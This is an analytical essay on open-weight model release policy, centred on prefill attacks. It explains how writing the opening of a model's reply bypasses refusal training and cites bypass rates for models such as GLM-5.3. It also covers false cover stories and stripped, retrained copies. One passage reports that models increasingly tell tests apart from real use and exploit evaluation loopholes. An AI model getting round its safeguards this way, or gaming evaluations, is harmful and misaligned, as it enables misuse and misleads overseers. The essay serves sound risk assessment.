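# Should known weaknesses such as prefilling count in the decision to publish a model's weights?

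## Open weights, prefilling and where a model's protections sit

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. Weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts until a model performs well. They hold what the model has learned, including any tendency to decline certain requests. Examples of open-weight models include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and the Kimi series from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. People can use a hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through a service that its developer or another company runs. They send a request, the company's computers produce the reply, and they never receive the weights.

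Moonshot AI offers Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, through its API and has also published the weights under a licence that lets people modify and redistribute them, as TechInformed reported. The model is the same whether someone uses Moonshot's service or runs a downloaded copy, but the protections around it are quite different.

### What the developer gives up

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some people had used Claude in ways that could have helped with biological weapons. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the company banned and reported accounts that misused its models, and used its findings to strengthen its safeguards. All of this depended on Anthropic running the model itself, which let it see the traffic and identify the accounts it came from.

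A developer that has published its weights can do none of this for the copies that other people run. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says the developer permanently loses the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve its safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control who has access, or withdraw the model. Hedlin (2026), who supports open weights, agrees in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that a developer cannot recall a model once someone has downloaded it.

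Not everyone who can download a model's weights can run them. Some open-weight models need specialised hardware, and one with 2.8 trillion parameters surely does. But this barrier doesn't last long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from a research institute that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

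People also redistribute stripped copies, which are open-weight models with their refusals removed. CBS News counted more than 8,000 models under the usual search term for such copies on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. The count is rough and may well include several repackagings of one model. Still, Peter Garraghan, the founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a stripped version.

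### Protections in the weights and around them

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests by changing its weights. Service-level safeguards are the filters, monitoring and account bans that a host applies outside the model.

Imagine a developer that doesn't want its model to give away the endings of detective novels. It trains the model to decline such questions. On its own website, it also filters every question and answer for spoilers, keeps a log, and closes the accounts of people who keep trying. If a reader asks the website who the murderer is, the question has to get past the filter and the model's training, and any answer has to get past the filter again. If the reader keeps trying, someone at the company may notice. A reader who has downloaded the weights faces only the trained refusal, because the other protections aren't part of the download, and is free to change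 the weights that produce that refusal.

AISI found that refusal training is "often easily reversible" for someone with access to the weights. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Microsoft and NVIDIA warned in a joint paper in October 2026 that later changes to a model can weaken its built-in protections while leaving its performance on tasks intact.

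The two companies describe the safeguards that a provider runs as "no longer universally enforceable" after release. A bank that runs an open-weight model for its staff can still add its own filters and access limits, as Microsoft and NVIDIA advise businesses to do. But nobody can make everyone else do the same, and a person who wants a harmful answer has no reason to install a filter.

Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless". That is about right for someone determined to remove them, but it seems too strong for ordinary users, who use the model unmodified and still encounter its refusals.

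### Prefilling

Prefilling is an interface feature that lets whoever runs a model write the opening of its reply, which the model then continues. It works because a language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it, whether the model or a person wrote it.

The ordinary uses of prefilling are mundane. In one example from Anthropic's documentation, the prompt describes a smart-home gadget and asks for its name, size, price and colour as structured data. The programmer prefills an opening brace, the character that begins that data format, and the model continues from there. The reply then contains the data without an introduction that might cause an error in the next program. Anthropic also recommended prefilling for keeping a character consistent in role-play. Huawei Cloud, which hosts models for business customers,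 suggests it for completing code, continuing an article or a story, and finishing an e-mail from its first words.

Prefilling matters for safety because refusal training mostly affects the opening of a reply. Refusals tend to start in a few ways. *From Threat to Tool* (2025) gave 2,000 harmful prompts to models from three families and counted how often each five-token opening appeared in the safe replies. Llama 3.1's ten most common openings all began with "I can't" and together accounted for 1,119 replies. Qwen's refusals often began with an apology, and Mistral's with a remark about what was important to note.

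Researchers can change how often a model refuses by intervening at the start of its reply. This is stronger evidence than stock phrases alone, since a refusal has to start somehow. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) placed a special marker at the start of replies during training, which made it possible to control a single model's refusal rate during generation without further training. *First Token Matters* (2026) tries to restore safe behaviour that reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before they answer) have lost. One of its interventions pushes the model's internal state towards refusal at only the first token of the reply.

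When someone else has already written the opening of a model's reply, the model may continue from it without reaching the point where it would have declined. This known weakness affects many models. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a study of small open-weight models, treats it as public knowledge and favours a safety classifier that checks the user's prompt, because a prefilled reply cannot interfere with that check. That may be good advice for a host, but a separate classifier protects a downloaded model only if the person running the model also chooses to run the classifier.

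A simpler remedy is for the host to stop offering prefilling. Anthropic still praised the feature in its 2025 documentation, though it already excluded the mode in which Claude reasons at length before answering. Claude models from 4.6 (February 2026) onward reject prefilled requests altogether. The software company Agno had to adapt its tools to the change, and its *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) shows that the change applied on Amazon's and Google's clouds as well as on Anthropic's own service. A customer of Databricks, which also serves Claude, met the same rejection with Claude Opus 4.7 and described it in *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*. The withdrawal therefore affected Claude users on all these services, including those who used prefilling only to get neatly formatted data.

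Other hosts have kept prefilling. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* lists it as a beta feature, and Huawei Cloud's instructions, updated in August 2026, still explain how to use it. SiliconFlow documents it for the language models on its platform. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, a guide for programmers who work with several providers, lists DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic as supporting it, though the newer Claude models no longer do.

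All of these companies could follow Anthropic. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot do the same for the copies people have downloaded. Moonshot can reject prefilled requests on its own service, but people who downloaded Kimi K3 run it with software they choose and decide what text the model continues from.

### Red-teaming and capability evaluation

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do in a dangerous field, whether or not it would normally refuse. People often treat the two as the same, which causes confusion about open-weight models.

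CBS News described how Mindgard red-teamed Kimi K2.6. Over about a week, the company got the model to produce material on weapons and attacks that it should have declined to give. This shows that the model's protections could be bypassed, but not whether the material was accurate or would have helped an attacker more than a library would.

AISI ran the other kind of test in July 2026 with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with closed American models whose system-level safeguards the testers had switched off, so that refusals would not hide what those models could do. One task was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one attempt out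 of ten, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. The testers reported separately that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

Both findings are needed to judge the danger. Weak refusals are a serious problem in a highly capable model but only an embarrassment in one that can't do much harm, and red-teaming alone would not show which kind of model a developer has.

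However, capability evaluations can underestimate what a model can do. AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimate open-weight models, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

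### How close open-weight models are to the best closed ones

The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to Epoch AI. For each day in that period, its researchers took the open-weight model with the highest score on their capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap on the index was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

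That figure depends on a generous rule, which counts an open-weight model as having caught up once the statistics can no longer rule it out. If the model's estimated score must be higher than the closed model's, the lag grows to six months. Epoch also suspects that its method understates the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and the leading closed developers sometimes don't release their most capable models.

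It's harder to say which way the gap is moving. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 Epoch report that put the gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Differences that large are probably due in large part to the method, so a change of a month or so is weak evidence of a trend.

In July 2026 AISI found that open-weight models lagged closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The 7-month figure comes from long simulated attacks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI warned that the result does not predict whether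 open-weight models will match the jump in cyber capability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. By October Z.ai had a newer model, GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months.

Later estimates of how far open-weight models lag differ. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores, and on 3 December had Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months, partly because of tighter American rules on renting out chips. The nine-month figure is a projection, but the same article gives Kimi K3.1 Pro a current score of 47 on a widely used index, compared with 65 for the leading closed model. These findings are compatible,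 because a much better closed model widens the gap in points at once, while the lag in time grows by only a day each day.

So a developer that publishes a leading open-weight model releases roughly the capabilities the best closed models had about three to seven months earlier, without the safeguards those models had. Should a developer that knows about a weakness such as prefilling act on that knowledge before publishing the weights?

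## What makes a weakness known, and why release makes it permanent

The case for acting before publication has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer knows about the weakness before it publishes the weights.
2. After publication, the developer cannot repair the weakness in the copies that people have downloaded.
3. The weakness affects how much harm follows from the release.
4. The developer can test for the weakness, or reduce it, at an acceptable cost.
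5. Therefore, the developer should account for the weakness before it publishes.

The argument is missing a principle that connects its factual premises to its conclusion about what a developer should do. The principle is roughly that anyone about to do something irreversible should use what they know about the harm it could cause, provided this isn't too burdensome. Few people would reject that. They are more likely to dispute the harm or the burden, or to mean something different by "account for".

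A developer that publishes a model's weights can't repair the published copies, so it has to act on known weaknesses before release. A company that hosts a model can fix them after launch.

### Five meanings of "account for"

A developer that knows about prefilling could respond in any of these ways:

- test the model it is about to publish, to find out how often prefilling gets past the refusals
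- disclose the weakness to the people who will download the model and build on it
- reduce the weakness, for instance through further training
- assume that the attack succeeds when it rates the model's risk, which means asking what the model could do for someone it never refuses
- withhold the weights, for a while or for good

Assuming that the attack succeeds takes no testing or training and only makes the risk rating less comfortable, whereas withholding the weights deprives everyone of whatever good the open model would have done. The premise about cost joins testing and reducing a weakness with "or", although testing probably takes much less work. If a developer can easily measure a weakness but has no good way to reduce it, the argument supports measuring it and rating the risk accordingly. It doesn't support delaying release until there is a fix.

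People can easily mean different things by "accounting for" a weakness. The objection that accounting for this one would end open weights, because all open-weight models share it, holds only if accounting for it means withholding the weights. A developer could also test for the weakness, report the result in the model's documentation and publish the weights as planned whatever the result, in which case its knowledge would have had no effect on the decision. Assuming success seems the hardest of the five to refuse, because it takes almost no effort and does affect the decision.

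### How much the developer has to know

If researchers have shown a weakness in other models but nobody has looked for it in the new one, the developer may have weak or strong evidence that the new model shares it. A plain yes or no is therefore not a very useful answer to whether the developer knows about the weakness.

How far a published result carries over to a new model depends on the cause of the weakness. A weakness caused by an odd batch of training data may be peculiar to one model, but prefilling exploits the way language models generate text, so a result for one model is evidence about others. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, February 2026), a study for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, found that all 50 open-weight models tested were vulnerable.

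The evidence becomes much better once someone reproduces the weakness on the model itself, because the developer then knows how often refusals fail. It matters whether they fail on one harmful request in a hundred or on ninety, and results for other models can give reason to worry but can't establish that rate.

A weakness found by the developer's own staff counts as known even if nobody else knows about it, but disclosing it is more complicated. Announcing it may teach attackers something new, whereas telling users about prefilling would not, because prefilling is already public knowledge.

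A company that has received an outsider's report of a weakness can't plead ignorance of it. But outsiders usually get an open-weight model on the same day as everyone else, so their reports tend to come too late to affect the decision to release it. *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (University of Waterloo, August 2026) announced that Waterloo researchers, working with FAR.AI, had defeated the safeguards of 21 popular open-weight models, all of them already released. Such a finding can't change the decision to release those models, but it counts as published evidence when their developers decide whether to release the next ones.

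Reports of a weakness may also fail to reach the developer. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many of the researchers they spoke to didn't know about existing channels, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Recipients don't pass reports on by default, so someone who finds a flaw that affects many models has to report it to each developer separately. If a weakness counted as known only once the developer received a report, one that anyone could read about online could still count as unknown.

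It seems best to count a weakness as known if the developer has good evidence that it affects the model, or would find such evidence in an ordinary search of the published research. By that standard, prefilling counts as known to every developer of open-weight models since February 2026 at the latest. It is less clear whether it was known before then. Some of the methods that Struppek and colleagues tried were already in circulation, but they report that the problem had received little systematic attention.

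When an attack has worked on other models, a developer has reason to test its own model and to assume until then that the attack works on it too. But to learn whether an attempt to reduce the weakness has succeeded, the developer needs measurements from the model itself.

### A useful feature and an untried attack

Prefilling has legitimate uses, but it can still be a weakness. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy about a system's safety, security or other undesirable effects. A model that continues a story from its opening words violates no policy. But if the developer trained the model to decline a request, and it complies because someone else wrote the start of its reply, the developer's policy has been violated. A developer can know about that flaw and still think prefilling is a good feature.

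The developer is trying to work out how much harm would follow from publishing, and this doesn't depend on whether the user has broken a rule. That answers a tougher version of the objection, which is that people who run their own copy may put whatever text they like into it, so there is no policy to violate. The objection might be right about who is to blame, and companies do draw such lines differently. Google, for example, distinguishes four categories of prompt attack, but its vulnerability programme accepts only three, and Google sends reports about forbidden content elsewhere.

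The other hard case is an attack that nobody has tried on the model in question. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, five months after the FAR.AI study appeared, so K3 was not among the 50 models tested. Without evidence that a new model is an exception, its developer should expect it to be vulnerable to prefilling, because all 50 models were. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating a chance from a run of results, puts the probability that the next model is vulnerable at 51/52, or about 98%. This estimate is rough because the 50 models include relatives of one another and a developer may have trained its new model specifically to resist prefilling. Struppek and colleagues also found that some large reasoning models partly resisted generic versions of the attack, though these models remained vulnerable to others.

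A developer may also believe that it has tested for a weakness when it hasn't. If its own service rejects prefilled requests, tests run through that service can't show how the model behaves when someone prefills its replies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing the affected parts of a model again whenever its release mode changes, rather than relying on earlier assessments. Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models, developed the framework together.

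### Why a patch doesn't reach every copy

Security researchers who find a software flaw commonly tell the vendor before the public, so that the vendor has time to prepare a patch. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains why this tends to work. Vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically.

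When OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019, it called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. One of two students who had replicated GPT-2 criticized the delay, pointing out that software researchers often wait only about a month before they publish, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

Patches are less effective for open weights than for ordinary software. A developer that learns of a weakness can train and publish a corrected version, but the old copies remain, and whoever holds one has to choose to replace it. A flaw in ordinary software usually endangers the person who installs the patch, which gives them good reason to install it, whereas the person who would have to replace a model vulnerable to prefilling may be the one who wants the harmful answer.

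Shevlane and Dafoe describe a slightly closer case from 2003, when a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of large buildings. There was no simple remedy short of giving those systems up. Nobody could send out a fix, so someone would have had to change the locks building by building. But even in that case, the owners wanted their locks to be secure.

A corrected model is still worth publishing. Tse and colleagues note that it helps only where others adopt it, but many would. For example, a company whose customers can prefill replies through its app has good reason to switch. The developer can also repair any copy it hosts itself, since Toh and Jain (2026) write in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that each means of control is lost "with respect to that copy", meaning the downloaded one. So the premise that a developer can't repair the weakness holds only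 for copies whose holders don't want a repair, though those are the copies that matter for deliberate misuse.

Withdrawing the model doesn't solve this either. Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2 in 2024 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required safety test. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people who had already downloaded it uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. The missed test doesn't mean the model was dangerous, but the case shows that a withdrawal can be too late within hours. A worse example is the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, which people discovered after its release could produce child sexual abuse material. It was eventually taken down, but Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported in December 2025 that it still circulates widely.

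An old copy matters less as newer models overtake it and defenders prepare for what it can do. But people with harmful requests have no reason to switch to a new model with firmer refusals unless it is also more capable and they can get past its refusals too.

For open weights, the period between training a model and publishing it is therefore the closest equivalent to a vendor's patching time. Some developers use it. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access and offered the model through its API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares the time between announcement and publication of the weights for five releases. OpenAI published the largest GPT-2 model after 264 days and Moonshot published Kimi K3 after eleven,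 while Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss came out on the day they were announced. These dates don't show how long each developer had been testing in private.

### What waiting is worth

In July 2025, a week before the planned launch of gpt-oss, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the model for more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", he wrote, as Gizmodo reported. His colleague Aidan Clark also said that the model "can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). OpenAI released it on 5 August, after a wait of about three weeks (Goldman, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, 2025).

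An example with invented numbers shows what determines whether it was sensible to wait. In the example, a model will be useful for ten months and do 10 units of good in each. There is an 80% chance that its known weakness is minor and causes 2 units of harm a month, and a 20% chance that it is serious and causes 40. The developer could find out which with a month of testing.

| Choice (all numbers invented) | If minor (80%) | If serious (20%) | Average |
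|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | +80 | −300 | +4 |
| Test for a month, then publish only if minor | +72 | 0 | +57.6 |
| Host the model now and test meanwhile; withdraw it after a month if serious | +80 | −30 | +58 |

Testing the model before publishing its weights is far better than publishing at once, because it avoids the loss of 300 and gives up one month's use. Publishing at once still does slightly more good than harm on average, so a developer that looked only at that figure would go ahead. For a hosted model, launching now (58) and testing first (57.6) are almost equal, since the company can withdraw the model when the result comes in. The model, the weakness and the odds are the same in both cases, so waiting is worth over 50 units more for the open-weight model only because nobody can take back published weights.

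With these payoffs, waiting beats immediate publication only if the chance of a serious weakness is above about 2.6%. At 1%, the developer should publish immediately. Waiting also helps only if the test could change the decision. If the developer would publish whatever it found, it loses a month and the average payoff falls from 4 to 3.6. Real tests are less reliable than this one, which also lowers their value.

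A developer can be almost certain that prefilling works on its model and still not know how much harm would follow, so waiting for more information can make sense even when the weakness is known.

Waiting can also give defenders time, for example to fix software before a model that is good at finding flaws becomes public. Commey works out the chance that a group of defenders with early access is ready before an adversary obtains an equivalent model elsewhere and before the public release. If defenders get ready at a rate μ and the adversary finds a substitute at a rate λ, and the early-access period lasts for a time τ, the chance is

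μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

In one of Commey's illustrations, the defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5 a year), the adversary needs three months (λ = 4) and the period is one year. The defenders' chance of success is then 11%, and no extension could raise it above one in nine (11.1%). Announcing a long delay therefore doesn't prove that anything has been gained. For a delay to help, the defenders have to be quick compared with the adversary, and Commey notes that nobody has yet measured either speed.

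### If a rival is about to publish an equal model

A developer might accept all of this and still argue that holding back would achieve nothing, because a rival will soon publish an equally capable model with the same weakness. The students who replicated GPT-2 published their version to make much the same point about OpenAI's delay.

Suppose that, in the example above, such a rival publishes after three months, and its model does exactly as much good and harm as the developer's. The developer's own release then makes a difference for only three months. Publishing at once is worth 1.2 on average, and testing first is worth 12.8. The stakes are much smaller than before, but testing first is still better, because the rival's model replaces the good the developer's model would have done as well as the harm. Testing first stops being better only if the rival publishes within about a month, which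 is roughly when the test ends.

A developer may still feel that it is losing a great deal by coming second, since it could lose customers and influence to the rival. That is a real loss for the company, but not for the world if people get an equally good model anyway. Commey argues that a company may release more than is good for society because it can gain from an open release, by drawing people to its products or setting a technical standard, while others bear the harm from misuse.

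Two models with equal test scores can differ greatly in who can use them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) for running Kimi K3, so most people can't substitute it for a model that runs on a laptop. Commey's model calculates what a release adds for a group by multiplying the released model's usefulness to that group by the chance that the group would otherwise still lack a substitute. At Commey's illustrative rate for sophisticated adversaries, 0.95 a year, that chance is 39% after one year. For casual wrongdoers with no other route to such a model, it stays close to 100% until someone publishes one that they can run.

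Shevlane and Dafoe would leave rivals out of the decision. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". Otherwise every developer can excuse itself by pointing to another. The publication Transformer saw this happening when DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025 without mentioning any safety tests. Transformer argued that this omission strengthens the case for American companies to cut corners on safety too, since if dangerous models are going to exist anyway, there seems little reason not to release another.

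This is persuasive against predictions about what a rival will do, which are easy to make and may help bring about the release they predict. It is less persuasive once the rival's model is out. Commey concludes that when an adversary already has an adequate substitute, withholding a model takes nothing away from that adversary and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Any estimate of the consequences of publishing a model should therefore take into account the models that anyone can already download.

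Even at its strongest, the objection counts mainly against withholding the weights. A rival's release gives a developer no reason to skip its own tests, leave known weaknesses undisclosed, or rate its model's risk as if the model's refusals would hold.

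## Whether protections that can be removed should count

A developer could accept all of this and still think prefilling is the wrong thing to worry about. Anyone who has a model's weights can train its refusals away, so it seems to make no difference whether the model resists prefilling. On this view, the developer should consider only what the model is capable of.

The factual part of this objection is hard to dispute. According to Tse and colleagues, a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. After Anthropic removed most of the refusals from Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the model could still do most of its normal tasks, as Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

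But resistance to prefilling isn't worthless just because someone can remove the model's refusals. It would be worthless only if everyone who would misuse the model were able and willing to remove them, or if somebody else did it for them. Clearly, not everyone is able and willing. Somebody else often does it for them, though not always and not immediately.

### How attackers differ

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes potential attackers by six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers.

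| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | writes prompts in existing interfaces | makes breakthroughs in what models can do |
| Prior domain knowledge | knows nothing relevant | has mastered the dangerous field |
| Organizational capacity | one person, or a cluster of up to four | an institution of 100 or more |
| Operational infrastructure | uses what anyone can obtain | runs large, lasting facilities |
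| Financial capacity | under $1,000 | over $10 million |
| Time horizon | under a day | over six months |

Technical sophistication matters most here. People in Zhang's second tier can run their own copy of a model, which is enough for prefilling. People in the third tier can also build elaborate software around a model, but only those in the fourth can change its weights. So people in the second and third tiers can prefill a reply but can't change the weights to remove refusals. If a hosting company offers prefilling, some people in the lowest tier can use it too.

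Zhang may be overestimating how hard it is to change weights. Tse and colleagues divide attackers into four types, and the second, skilled developers, can already alter models with public tools on a single machine. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel go further in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, writing that making a released model misbehave takes little expertise or money. Still, nobody claims that it takes no expertise or money, and some people give up at the first obstacle.

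The attributes can also vary separately. Zhang's example is a small group of extremists with little money and no special facilities, but plenty of patience and knowledge of the dangerous field. Such a group could be very dangerous but unable to retrain a model. A developer that pictures only "a sophisticated attacker" or "a novice" will probably miss this kind of group.

Developers rarely describe attackers in this much detail. Zhang looked at the safety policies of twelve companies and found that some named no attacker, while others used labels such as "low-skilled" without explaining them. The AI company Magic was unusually specific. Its policy mentions a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and a million dollars on computing. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which publish the weights of their models, had disclosed almost nothing of this kind. That is unfortunate, because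 nobody can assess the objection without some idea of who the attackers are.

### Large models and small ones

The size of the model also matters. Tse and colleagues write that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so they expect mostly well-resourced attackers to misuse them. The cheaper a model is to run, the less effort it takes to adapt it for harmful use. Z.ai has an interest in this conclusion because it publishes very large models, but the conclusion is still plausible.

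People outside big organizations may also be able to misuse large models, because most people pay a host for each request instead of running the models themselves. In one of Anthropic's cyber tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash worked for eight hours and needed 20 minutes of human attention. Kumari reports that this cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

Someone who retrains a large model, by contrast, also has to find somewhere to run it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* notes that a copy of GLM-5.3 stripped of its protections would need an enormous amount of computing power to run at a workable speed. If a host serves the original model and allows prefilling, prefilling could be much cheaper than running a stripped copy, even when the copy is free to download. This advantage disappears if a host starts serving the stripped copy.

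So the objection is stronger for a model that runs on a laptop than for a very large model that people mostly use through hosting services.

### The cheapest route

Suppose there are three ways past a model's refusals: prefilling, retraining the model oneself, and downloading a copy that someone else has stripped. Each has a cost, which includes money, time and trouble. Call these costs *p*, *r* and *s*. Someone who wants a harmful answer will usually take the cheapest route, so getting past the refusals costs

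min(*p*, *r*, *s*).

If the developer makes its model resist prefilling, the effort required becomes min(*r*, *s*). This only stops people who would have made the effort *p* but won't make the new one. If a stripped copy is already as easy to use as prefilling, the resistance stops nobody.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a month want harmful answers from a model. Of these, 700 would go to at most $30 worth of trouble to get them, 250 to at most $500, and 50 to at most $20,000. Prefilling costs $20 and retraining costs $5,000.

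| Situation (all numbers invented) | Cheapest route | People who succeed each month |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling works | prefilling, $20 | 1,000 |
| Prefilling fails, and there is no stripped copy | retraining, $5,000 | 50 |
| Prefilling fails, and a stripped copy takes $50 of trouble to find and run | stripped copy, $50 | 300 |
| Prefilling fails, and a stripped copy takes $20 of trouble | stripped copy, $20 | 1,000 |

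Before anyone publishes a stripped copy, resistance to prefilling stops 950 of the 1,000 people who would otherwise succeed each month. It stops 700 once a stripped copy is available but awkward to use, and no one once a convenient copy is available. If the awkward copy appears after one month and the convenient one two months later, the resistance prevents 950 + 700 + 700 = 2,350 of the year's 12,000 successes, or about a fifth. This is still some benefit, though much less than the 95% it would prevent if no stripped copy appeared.

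These figures are counts of people, who differ in how much harm they do. Suppose each of the 250 does five times as much harm as each of the 700, and each of the 50 does a hundred times as much. Before a stripped copy exists, resistance to prefilling stops 95% of the people but prevents only 28% of the harm, because the 50 get through regardless.

The value of resistance therefore depends on the kind of harm. Fraud and harassment grow with the number of people who commit them, so stopping those who give up easily reduces the harm. If a model could help someone cause a pandemic, one success might be enough, even if 950 others had given up. A developer worried about that kind of harm should pay much more attention to the people whom refusals won't stop.

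### The first stripped copy

In the example, one person spends $5,000 on retraining, and everyone else can then get the result for $50 or less. Tse and colleagues make the same point about real models. A professional team can make a difficult modification once and publish the result, so low-resource users don't need to make it themselves.

This makes the first stripped copy far more important than the average attacker's skill. If each of the 50 people who can afford retraining has an independent 2% chance of publishing a stripped copy in any month, the chance that at least one of them does so in the first month is

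1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%.

The chance that someone removes the protections by retraining the model is about 95% within three months. If the model is so large that only five people could retrain it, the chance is about 10% in the first month and 70% within a year. So if the largest models are hard to alter, their protections can last a good deal longer, though probably not permanently.

According to Tom's Hardware, people who make copies of models with the protections removed do so mainly to help security testers simulate attacks. Someone who would never help a criminal may publish such a copy because it is useful for their own work, and criminals can then download it too.

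People make many of these copies of popular models. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of stripped versions of gpt-oss followed its release. They don't say how many days passed before the first working one, which a developer would most like to know.

A copy with its protections removed may also perform worse than the original or still refuse some requests. Anthropic's altered copy of GLM-5.3 refused 6% of harmful requests, and its altered copy of GLM-5.3-Flash refused 14%. These are small obstacles, and a later copy can improve on an earlier one.

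### Figures from GLM-5.3

Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 are close to a real case of the three-route example. Tom's Hardware reported that the model Z.ai released refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models. A deceptive cover story got past its refusals 64% of the time, and prefilling 92%. If not refusing counts as success, the altered model complied 94% of the time, only two points more than prefilling achieved without retraining. Anthropic may not have measured the two in exactly the same way, so the two-point difference means little. But the figures suggest that an attacker who can prefill GLM-5.3 has hardly any reason to retrain it.

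The example also left out telling the model a false cover story, which requires no control over the software and no special skill. If Z.ai had made GLM-5.3 completely resistant to prefilling, the cover story would presumably still have worked 64% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 64% chance, someone who tried three times would succeed at least once about 95% of the time, although in reality some requests probably fail however often someone repeats them.

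A developer that reduces one weakness should therefore find out which remaining weakness is easiest to exploit. Spending months on prefilling would make little sense if telling the model a simple lie works nearly as well.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and doesn't publish its own models' weights, so it has a commercial reason to present open-weight models as unsafe. Its claim that GLM-5.3's refusals are weak does fit FAR.AI's results for other open-weight models.

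### People who aren't trying to get past refusals

The objection is about people who want to misuse a model. Most users don't want to, and it matters little to them that somebody else could retrain it.

A teenager might, in a bad moment, ask a homework app built on an open-weight model about ways to hurt himself. He won't retrain the model or look for a copy with its protections removed, so a removable protection still works if it makes the model decline and suggest talking to someone. Tse and colleagues similarly defend add-on filters because they help prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated attackers.

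Ordinary refusals are enough to stop a teenager who doesn't know what prefilling is. Resistance to prefilling matters more to the company that runs the app he uses. It may host the unaltered model and want to offer prefilling to its customers. Some of those customers will try to get harmful answers, and they can't change the weights on the company's computers. If the model still refuses when someone prefills its reply, the company can keep the feature. Otherwise, the company has to turn the feature off, add its own filter, or accept the misuse.

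A host can do any of these without the developer's help, which limits how much sturdier refusals add. But many small companies won't, particularly if nobody has told them about the weakness. Refusals that survive prefilling give these companies some protection by default.

Businesses can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on harmless, commonly used data weakened a model's safety training. A company that trains a model on its own customer-service records may end up with weaker refusals and not notice. A model could withstand this kind of training and still be vulnerable to prefilling, or the reverse. Still, resistance to accidental weakening is another reason not to treat protections as worthless just because a determined person can remove them.

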